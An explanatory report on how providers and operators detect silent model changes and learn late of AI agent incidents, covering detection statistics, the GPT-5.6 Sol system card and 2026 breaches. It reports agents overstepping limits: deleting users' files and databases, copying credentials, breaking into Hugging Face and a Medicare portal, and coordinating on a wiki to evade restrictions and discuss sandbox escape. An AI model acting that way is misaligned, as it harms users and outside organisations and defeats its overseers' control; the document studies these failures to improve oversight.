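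Anthropic needed weeks to find faults in its own servers in the summer of 2025. From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server, which gave worse answers. Users began to complain in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, according to its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). By the time it opened an investigation in late August, two more faults had appeared, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic deployed its main fixes between 2 and 12 September, published the report on 17 September, and finished installing the routing fix by 18 September.

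The routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same exchange were likely to go there too, so some users had repeated problems while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The fleet average again did not show what was happening to particular users, and using a fixed snapshot would not have protected them because the error was not in the weights.

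Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. One of the later faults was especially hard to find. Some steps in the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which word was most likely. Engineers had worked around one effect of this mismatch in December 2024. They removed the workaround the following August, believing they had solved the underlying problem, and exposed a second error that it had been hiding. The same prompt could then work once and fail the next time, and the fault could come or go depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

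Three changes by Anthropic affected Claude Code's behaviour in the spring of 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, to save time. On 26 March, a change meant to make it cheaper and faster to resume old sessions kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, so it no longer had a record of why it had done things. On 16 April, a new line in the system prompt limited the length of the model's answers, and one test later showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic reversed the changes after 34, 15 and 4 days. Users noticed the problems first, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gave Anthropic's full explanation on 23 April, 50 days after the first change.

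API customers were unaffected. Many Anthropic staff used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, which helped hide the faults from them. Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, examined 6,852 session files and concluded that the agent had shifted from studying code first towards editing it straight away. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's account closely fits the symptoms she described but does not confirm everything in her analysis.

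These cases do not show how often silent updates happen, because they became public only after enough people complained and the provider chose to investigate and explain. A change that slightly affected a few hundred hospitals, or one that operators blamed on their own mistakes, would probably never be publicly explained.

### Why providers change models without notice

Providers have good reasons to keep changing their models. They need to fix faults and respond to new attacks, and, as Ferrario and Hatherley point out, a model that never changed would gradually fit the world less well. Cost and speed are also reasons, as the changes to Claude Code show. Some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed to have frozen. Most of these reasons do not justify keeping a change quiet. Anthropic did explain the lower reasoning setting in a message inside the product. Users still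 complained that the model seemed less intelligent, but the message gave them a chance to connect the problem to the new setting and restore the old one.

Security is a better reason for a provider to say little about a change. A precise description of a new filter could help attackers get around it, and a provider that discovers a dangerous fault should fix it before writing release notes. But the provider can still disclose, perhaps a few days later, that it changed a filter on a certain date. The date may be enough to help an operator work out why refusals began.

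The number of changes is a more serious obstacle. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that telling users about every update would overload them and disrupt their work. They are right about alerts, especially for someone like the registrar in the stroke case. But a public, dated list of updates would interrupt nobody, and a hospital's technical staff could check it when something looked odd.

Providers may also stay silent because they expect a change to be too small to matter. OpenAI gave this reason for not announcing the GPT-4o update, which it had expected to be "fairly subtle". Its tests had not shown how users would experience the change, so it could not judge well what they needed to know. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist a general duty of this kind, because it would add costs, expose them to more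 audits and reduce their freedom to make changes.

Such a duty would not cover changes that the provider does not know it has made. Anthropic could not have announced the routing error on 5 August. It knew about the change to its servers on 29 August but thought it routine, and its engineers did not immediately connect it with the sharp rise in complaints that day. Customers with a dated list of such changes might have made the connection sooner, since they knew when their own problems had started.

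## Can operators detect a change in a model for themselves?

Operators who can reach a model through an API can check for changes without waiting for the provider to announce them. They can send the same request on different dates and compare the answers. Because a model's words are partly random, they need a collection of answers from each date. They then use a *two-sample test* to assess whether both collections could plausibly have come from the same distribution. In practice, this is work for a deployer's technical staff rather than a doctor in the middle of a shift.

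### Log-probability tracking

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the reply. These *log probabilities* carry far more information than the words. If an update lowered the chance that a reply begins with "Hello" from 61% to 54%, an operator who saw only the words would need several hundred replies from before the update and several hundred from after it to be confident of the difference. An operator who saw the log probabilities can detect it within a few requests.

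Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turned this into a very cheap test. They send the single letter "x", ask for a reply of one token with its log probabilities, and repeat the request N times on each of two occasions. The values fluctuate even if nobody has changed the model, because the servers process each request alongside other customers' requests and on varying hardware, which slightly alters the arithmetic. So they average each token's log probability over the N requests. An API lists only the top few tokens, and when a token is missing from one reply's list, they give it the lowest value on that list. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

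S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₖ − bₖ|) / k

Here k is the number of different tokens that appeared, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i on the first and second occasions.

Suppose an operator sends four requests on Monday and four on Friday, and three tokens appear (the values are invented):

| Token | Monday average | Friday average | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
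| Hello | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.12 |
| It | −1.60 | −1.45 | 0.15 |
| The | −2.40 | −2.49 | 0.09 |

S is (0.12 + 0.15 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.12. To see whether chance could produce a value that large, the operator runs a *permutation test*, which pools all eight replies, splits them into two groups of four regardless of date, and recalculates S for each of the 70 possible splits. If individual replies vary by only about 0.01 around their averages, exchanging one Monday reply for one Friday reply roughly halves S, and an even mixture brings it close to zero. Only the true split and the same split with the group labels reversed reach 0.12. The p-value is the share of splits with an S at least as large as the observed one, here 2/70, or about 3%. By the usual 5% standard, the operator would conclude that something had changed. With more requests there are too many splits to list, so Chauvin and colleagues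 draw them at random.

To measure how sensitive the test is, they took five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and made 58 variants of each. They made some variants by training the model further on 1 to 512 examples, and others by deleting weights or adding random noise. They scored the test by its AUC, which here is the probability that S is higher when they compare the original with an altered model than when they compare the original with itself. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1.

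Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, a test using 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 0.878, and one that compares the text of longer replies scored 0.670. The confidence intervals of the top two overlap, so the small lead of log-probability tracking may be luck. At GPT-4.1's prices, sampling one model hourly would cost about $0.14 a year with log probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer replies.

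Anyone who tests every hour at the 5% level should expect about 438 false alarms a year, so continuous monitoring needs a stricter rule. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a stricter rule reduces false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 *endpoints* (particular models as served by particular companies) every hour for more than four months, and used a very strict rule for detecting changes. They compared each run of 24 samples with the 24 before it, and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The change from Monday to Friday in the invented example would have been much too small to count.

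They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served such models, but that only partly explains the imbalance. Calculated from their published totals, the rate was about 1.1 suspected changes per endpoint per year for the companies serving open-weight models, and about 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none, but by the rule of three, their true rate could still be as high as one change per endpoint every 2.3 years.

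Nobody outside the companies can check how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

### When the API returns only text

Most services do not offer log probabilities. Of 710 endpoints that responded through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, only 164 returned them. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there.

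In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed an alternative that needs only the text of the model's replies. They set the temperature to zero, so that the model should always pick the most probable token, and look for *border inputs*, prompts for which the two most probable tokens are almost exactly tied. On such a prompt, tiny fluctuations in the server's arithmetic determine which token the model picks, so the reply varies. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the model then picks the same token every time.

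Low temperature makes these prompts sensitive to small changes in a model. If a model is choosing between two tokens and the first token's score exceeds the second's by d, it picks the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)), where T is the temperature. Suppose an update raises d from 0 to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises from 50% to 51%, which would take thousands of replies to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 50% to more than 99%. On an ordinary prompt with d = 1, the probability at that lower temperature is practically 100% both before and after the update, so operators could not detect the update from the replies.

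Finding border inputs is mostly trial and error. Chauvin and colleagues send many one-token prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one reply. They found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how thoroughly they searched. They sample each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference, then three times at each later check. A prompt with two replies that are still equally likely will give three identical replies a quarter of the time by chance, so that result from one prompt is weak evidence that the model has changed. Five such prompts would all do so only about once in a thousand checks.

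On altered versions of nine open-weight models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best competing method that also read only text cost $67 to reach 0.88. Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matches a public record that the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model on 29 January. The method fails where a service hides the model's reasoning, because the operator cannot see the first token the model produces.

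### Testing resold access

Some operators buy access from a *relay*, a reseller that passes requests on to other companies' models. A relay can make money by secretly substituting a cheaper model. If it has done so since the first day, comparing its outputs on two dates would not reveal the substitution. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the relay with a trusted source, usually the developer's own API.

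The testers ask five questions that each have a limited set of answers, such as picking a number, a letter or a colour. Models tend to favour certain answers, and these differ from model to model. The testers collect 1,000 answers to each question from the trusted source once, and then 50 to each from the relay. They compare the counts for each question and combine the five p-values, giving most weight to the smallest, so that one revealing question can count even if the other four are uninformative. They estimated the cost of a check for four models, at between $0.003 and $0.048. They also tested 16 models in all 240 combinations of a genuine model and a substitute. The substitute's results clearly differed from the genuine model's, even when both belonged to the same developer's family.

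Unlike the tests that compare two dates, this one can also suggest which model the operator is getting instead. With ten answers per question, Miao and colleagues identified the right substitute among 15 candidates in 99.9% of simulated cases. They could also estimate the share of requests going to the substitute. With 50 answers per question and half the requests going to it, the typical error was about 6 percentage points. These estimates come from simulations based on stored answers, and they have not yet been tested on live relays that mix models. A dishonest relay could also evade the test by recognising the five questions and sending them to the genuine model.

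Partial substitution is harder to detect. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a test detected every full substitution after eight turns of conversation, but only about 35% of cases in which the relay had a one-in-four chance of substituting another model on each turn. Accidental faults can affect an even smaller share of requests. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, an operator sending one test request an hour for a day would have had about an 18% chance of reaching the wrong server at least once, assuming each request was routed independently.

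### What a detected change does not tell the operator

A positive result shows that the outputs have changed, but it usually cannot show whether the cause was new weights, a new system prompt or a different server. The change may also be harmless. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the replies with an earlier set. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. A month earlier, nearly every check of one open-weight model at another host, DeepInfra, had triggered an alarm, while checks of the model developer's own endpoint had triggered none. An operator using DeepInfra would soon have started ignoring the alarms.

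Greater sensitivity can make this worse. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that different serving software shifts a model's log probabilities even when the model still chooses the same tokens. Text-based tests have a similar problem. When Miao and colleagues gave the genuine GPT-6 Sol a persona or a long neutral context, their test rejected it every time. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for such legitimate differences by looking for individual replies that are unusual for the advertised model, since a changed setting tends to shift all the replies together. That suits a customer who suspects fraud, but a hospital may well want to know about a changed system prompt.

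The amount of statistical change also doesn't reliably show which answers got worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates to small open-weight models. Each update raised average accuracy, but on a set of 164 programming tasks, each new version failed between 10 and 17 that its predecessor had solved. They tried several warning signs, including the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved. None worked best for every kind of task and every update.

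### Rerunning the operator's own tasks

Operators can learn more about the consequences of a change by rerunning a fixed set of tasks from their own work, with agreed answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small set of important cases and past failures. The operator reruns it whenever the provider, model version, prompts or documents change, and looks for new factual errors or weaker refusals rather than identical wording. Operators don't know when a silent update happens, so they also need to run the tests on a schedule. In the stroke case, the hospital could have rerun old scans from elderly patients, if the software allowed it. But the company had retrained the software only four days before the patient arrived, so a weekly run would have had only a four-in-seven chance of catching the change in time.

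The test tasks need to resemble the work the operator uses the model for. The company Fullscript explains in *benchmarking the agents that write our code* that it could not tell from public tests which coding agent was best for its own software, so it built a set of tasks from its own code and graded the results with its own tests. The set was meant for choosing between agents, but rerunning it could also reveal that an agent had changed.

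A task set is much less sensitive than log probabilities. Suppose a model fails 10 of 200 tasks in March and 16 in April. Even if the model had not changed, a difference at least that large between the totals would arise by chance more than one time in five. The operator can learn more from the same data by comparing the results task by task. If six tasks newly fail and none newly passes, the operator can calculate how likely that is without a real change. Each switch would be equally likely to go either way, so the probability of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%.

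One failed task is weak evidence that a model has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one for safe encoding the next, and suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change was the cause. The failure could also have been chance, and running the task several times on both days would have helped to show which it was. A fixed set of tests also misses whatever nobody thought to include. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends adding "canary" cases that reveal a model's characteristic behaviour, but few people would have thought to write one for goblins.

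DailyBench, a public project that tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. That is a lot for a volunteer, but a hospital could easily afford it. The hospital's main expense would probably be the staff time needed to write the tasks and check the answers. An operator can also combine the two approaches by running a cheap statistical test every hour and rerunning the task set on fixed dates and whenever the test raises an alarm. The fixed dates are useful because a test of the first token can miss a change that affects only later parts of a reply.

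### Whether the contract allows it

Some terms of service may forbid these tests. Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking, and Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking". Abraham and Bucknall also note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products. Those clauses could plausibly cover benchmarking too.

The competing-product clauses probably matter less to a hospital that reruns its own cases than to a rival laboratory or a company that publishes comparisons, because the hospital is not building a competing model. But Anthropic enforced such a clause in July 2025, when it withdrew OpenAI's API access, and press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among its concerns, according to Abraham and Bucknall. They propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing, which could require testers to disclose their methods,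 notify the provider and have no commercial purpose. The last condition would suit academic researchers, but it could exclude a software company that only wants to know whether the model it pays for has changed.

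## Why are operators surprised by behaviour that the maker has documented?

Operators would have less need to test models themselves if providers measured the models' behaviour and published what they found. OpenAI did this before the general release of its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reporting that Sol went beyond its users' intentions more often than the previous model. Within a week of the release, developers were complaining that Sol had deleted their files and databases without asking.

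### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) appeared on 26 June, when only a small group of trusted partners could use the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July, with the general release. Both open with nearly the same summary, which includes a warning that GPT-5.6, when used as a coding agent, had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, "though absolute rates remain low".

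OpenAI based this partly on a simulation. It took records of internal coding sessions, cut them off partway, and had both models continue from the same points while another model imitated the computer's responses. When Sol had to tell a simulated session from the real one, it was wrong 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

An automatic monitor then graded the continuations from 0 to 4. Level 3 is misaligned behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 applies only if the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan, which OpenAI had not observed in Sol.

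Sol took level-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, both in the simulation and in OpenAI's monitoring of real internal use. The card charts the comparison, but its text gives no figure for how often these actions occurred. OpenAI does give a figure for ordinary conversations, forecasting that 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's turns would violate its harassment policy.

The card does describe individual cases. One user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. When Sol could not find them where it looked, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running there and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone, and stopped when the user objected. In another case, a user asked Sol to keep a job running, and it searched hidden files for login credentials and copied them to another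 machine. OpenAI says this happens because the model is too eager to finish the task and tends to assume it may do anything the user has not explicitly and unambiguously forbidden.

A separate test measured whether a model can finish a job without overwriting a user's changes. Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, which OpenAI describes as slightly lower than GPT-5.5's 0.88. The scores appear to be shares of test cases. If so, failures rose from 12% to 17%, an increase of about 40%. The cases were deliberately difficult, so neither percentage is the failure rate in everyday use.

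### What happened in July

Soon after the release, Matt Shumer, an investor who runs the AI company OthersideAI, wrote that Sol had deleted "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac. His screenshot showed the command rm -rf, which deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash. A few days later, the Brazilian developer Bruno Lemos reported the loss of a live production database. In his screenshot, Sol wrote that it had run destructive tests by mistake and cleared the tables. A third developer, Joey Kudish, said that Sol had completed his task correctly and then started a cleanup he had not requested. Sol gave a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, a second agent working under it, which began deleting files from his home directory. Kudish had backups and recovered.

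Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, compiled the three accounts and noted that nobody had confirmed that a single flaw was behind them. The accounts rest on posts and screenshots, which outsiders cannot check against the machines' records. The OECD's incident-monitor entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, does not independently confirm them, because an AI system wrote its text from press coverage.

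Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex engineers, confirmed part of the story. He wrote that the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions. In his statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, he said this most commonly happened in full access mode, which lets the agent run directly on the user's computer. The users had turned on neither the *sandbox*, a barrier that limits what the agent can reach, nor auto review, which checks for high-risk actions and rejects them. Sol then tried to change $HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's home directory, to point to a temporary directory, and deleted the home directory by mistake.

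Sottiaux's statement does not identify the users. His explanation would fit Shumer's account and perhaps Kudish's, but a mistake about a home directory does not explain why Sol would run destructive tests on a database. Vaughan (2026) claims in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that every reported deletion happened in full access mode with no sandbox, which is stronger than "most commonly".

It is also unclear how new the behaviour was. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), an unverified post on OpenAI's developer forum, one user describes losing files from the desktop and several project folders in March while using GPT-5.4 with full access. If the report is accurate, someone who lost files in July could not have known whether the problem began with Sol or had existed for months.

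### Why the warning did so little

The warning is on page 1 of the card, at the end of a point that begins with cyberattacks, and anyone who read the summary would have come across it. The card's length, with contents running to page 79, therefore doesn't fully explain the surprise. The summary doesn't mention deleted data, which first comes up on page 18, and the case of the three virtual machines is on page 20. Press reports don't record whether Shumer, Lemos or Kudish had opened the card. At least one journalist, Buntz (2026), had read it before the general release, but the headline he chose for *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* was about the model sometimes cheating.

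A careful reader would still have had trouble using the warning, because the risk from a low rate depends on how many tasks someone runs. Suppose, for illustration, that Sol takes a level-3 action once in 10,000 tasks. A developer who gives it 20 tasks a day for 250 working days runs 5,000 tasks a year, with about a 39% chance of at least one such action. A company with 50 such developers should expect about 25 a year. Both would probably want backups and a sandbox, even though OpenAI could fairly call the rate low. Sottiaux's later assurance that the deletions happen "extremely rarely" is hard to use for the same reason.

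The rate also depends on how people use the model. OpenAI suspects that the highest reasoning settings contribute to the overreach, and has seen stronger effects when the system prompt emphasises persistence. Its measurements come from its own staff, and it cautions that they do not directly measure safety outside the company. So a developer who tells Sol to keep going until everything works knows that the risk is higher than average, but not how much higher.

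Comparing Sol with GPT-5.5 helps only people who know how often GPT-5.5 oversteps. New users don't know this, and experienced users may have had a misleading impression, because OpenAI had deployed earlier models with extra prompting to help the models avoid overwriting users' data. For GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead, so that the model could work more independently. People who learned to trust GPT-5.5 after safely giving it wide permissions had been using a model with that extra safeguard.

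Shumer's own experience with Sol would not have shown him how likely a deletion was either. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quoted him on release day as someone who had compared Sol with Anthropic's Fable on many tasks. But even a few hundred tasks without a deletion would have been little evidence that one would not happen later.

The warning also came at the wrong time, because users make the important decision when they grant full access, which may be weeks after they last read anything about the model. In press reports, none of the three developers mentions seeing a notice at that point about Sol's tendency to overstep. A general caution that full access is risky would not have told them that the risk had grown, because it would have applied equally to every earlier model. The measures that Sottiaux promised, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6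 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, apply much closer to the time of that decision. They include steering more users towards safer permission modes, changing the model's standing instructions and adding safeguards to the software around it. By 20 August, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a second-hand report, Codex was checking the target of every deletion command before running it, which would protect even people who have never heard of the system card.

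### Were the users to blame?

Vaughan thinks the deletions should not have surprised anyone. OpenAI had published its warning 13 days before the general release and advised people to supervise the model's work, especially in long sessions. The users had also switched off protections that could have stopped the damage. This is a reasonable criticism of Shumer, who acknowledged using full access mode. An experienced developer should also know to keep backups of a production database.

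Many developers take the same view. In September a user of Claude Code lost about 48,000 files, and TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that commenters on Reddit overwhelmingly blamed his lack of skill and backups. Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare* reports that Lemos had once defended Sol in the same way, arguing in an internal discussion that the first reported case came from the user's settings. He then lost his own database. People have little reason to report a loss that they blame on carelessness.

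OpenAI did not blame its users. Sottiaux wrote that the deletions were "not how we want the system to behave", even in full access mode. I think he was right to make that distinction. Someone who grants full access accepts that the agent can delete anything, but not that it is likely to. The danger of granting that permission depends on how often the model makes such mistakes, and only OpenAI was in a position to estimate that.

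The advice to supervise also has limits, since Claude Code removed those 48,000 files in less than two minutes. Another developer, Sebastien Guillemot, was watching and interrupted Claude while it deleted his 700 GB home directory, but too late to save most of it, and he had to reconstruct his work from other records. Kudish's backups gave him better protection, so a prominent instruction to make a backup first might have done more good than the advice to watch.

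Guillemot's case shows another weakness of system cards, which is that a user may read the card for one model and then be switched to another. He had asked Claude Fable to write a script that would clean up temporary files. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Anthropic's software flagged the script as risky and automatically switched him to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would refuse to delete the home directory. It then reused the same variable name when cleaning up after the test, and so deleted the home directory. Even if Guillemot had memorised Fable's card, he would have learned nothing from it about Opus 4.8. Readers of Sol's card faced a milder form of this problem from August, when OpenAI had two versions in use under one name.

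### What hospitals can learn from public summaries

Hospitals often have less information than Sol's users did. The FDA publishes a summary for most of the medical devices it authorises in the United States. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, examined the summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 2023. Nearly half did not describe the study's design, and more than 95% gave no demographic information about the patients. Only about a quarter reported *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that a device detects. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) covers 1,012 devices and scores their summaries out of 17. The average score was 3.3, and it had risen by less than one point since the FDA issued guidelines in 2021.

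A manufacturer may tell its customers more than it puts in the public summary, so these audits don't show everything hospitals know. But a hospital comparing products before buying would often find no usable error rate. In the stroke case, the registrar would have needed a figure for elderly patients, and few summaries record how old the patients were.

Published figures can also mislead. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where the AUC is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University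 of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63.

The Michigan study's other results were more useful to a ward. At the alert threshold used in the study, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those alerts was for a patient with sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, so it added little to what the doctors were already doing. Nobody could have calculated these numbers from Epic's AUC, even if the AUC had held up there, because they depend on the threshold, how common sepsis is, and how quickly staff recognise it without help.

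These results describe an old version of the model at one hospital. Epic changed the model in 2022, as STAT reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022). It adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and started recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Local training should make the model fit each hospital better, but models at two hospitals may then behave differently, so each hospital needs to measure its own missed cases and false alarms.

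## Why do AI developers learn late what their own agents have done?

Providers hold records that hospitals and individual users lack, but those records may go unread. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both found out weeks or months late that their own agents had entered or altered other organisations' computer systems during training or tests. In these cases the provider was also the operator.

### Four timelines

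The table lists four *misalignment incidents*, events in which an AI system acted against what its developers or users intended.

| Event | Developer aware | Affected party told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' posts on a dormant German wiki, from 24 May | Visits from OpenAI's network on 21 June; leadership reportedly some weeks before 4 September | A moderator noticed the posts in June | 4 September, by outside researchers |
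| OpenAI agent's access to an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, by Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July, after warning signs from late May | Hugging Face found the attack itself; OpenAI told it of its agents' role on 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Anthropic models' breaches during tests, from April | After the Hugging Face attack prompted a search | Unclear | 30 July |

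The Medicare case has the best-documented delay, because the Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security staff had documented the access by 12 August, about eight weeks after it happened, by searching records of billions of agent runs. They told no one for about another four weeks, until they emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

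The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and the agency rated the impact as low. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The agency closed the portal five days after the email was sent, so a two-line message in mid-August could have led it to do so about four weeks earlier. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted this at a parliamentary hearing in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him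 as saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

It is less clear what OpenAI knew about the wiki, and when. DSEWiki, a site for German software developers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Then agents using more than 3,700 names began using it to exchange test answers and ways around their restrictions. A moderator noticed in June and started deleting the posts. On 21 June someone using OpenAI's network browsed the site, and the editing stopped the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The timing suggests that somebody at the company saw the posts and stopped the agents. The public learned of the posts 75 days later from the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers.

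Sources differ on the number of edits and how long the activity lasted. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), a machine-written summary, gives more than 15,000 edits. SiliconANGLE gives roughly 17,000 on DSEWiki and 18,000 including other sites. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives a duration of six weeks. Fortune (2026) gives roughly two months, which would mean the posts continued into July. Different starting dates may explain part of the difference in duration, since Willison lists test edits on another wiki from 11 May, six weeks before 22 June.

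Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests going back to April. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta all found such behaviour after the Hugging Face attack prompted them to search. Without that attack, they might not have read the records until much later.

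### The warnings before Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's website, where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a hacking test they were taking. By then, OpenAI's staff had been seeing signs of trouble for more than six weeks.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the attack, around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. The on-call staff traced it to agents in the hacking test, identified the message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded a shared service until it failed. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They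 closed the weaknesses they knew about, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July were not aware of the message board or of the importance of the agents' communication. Yet on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen activity on it in May. Ferrario and Hatherley's description of information that exists but does not reach the people who need it applies to these leaders as well as to a doctor on a ward.

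The on-call staff had a difficult judgement to make in June, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things and some alarms are normal. To see that this run was different, the staff would have needed a baseline for such tests, including how often agents reach beyond the systems they are meant to attack. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that unauthorised communication between agents and probing of systems outside the task had both become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack. Staff could in principle have tracked both rates at the time, although OpenAI found the increases using a monitor it had improved with hindsight.

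Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alarm flagged agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Staff investigating the alarm found login credentials for Hugging Face among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same event. OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection if its agents had not also attacked OpenAI.

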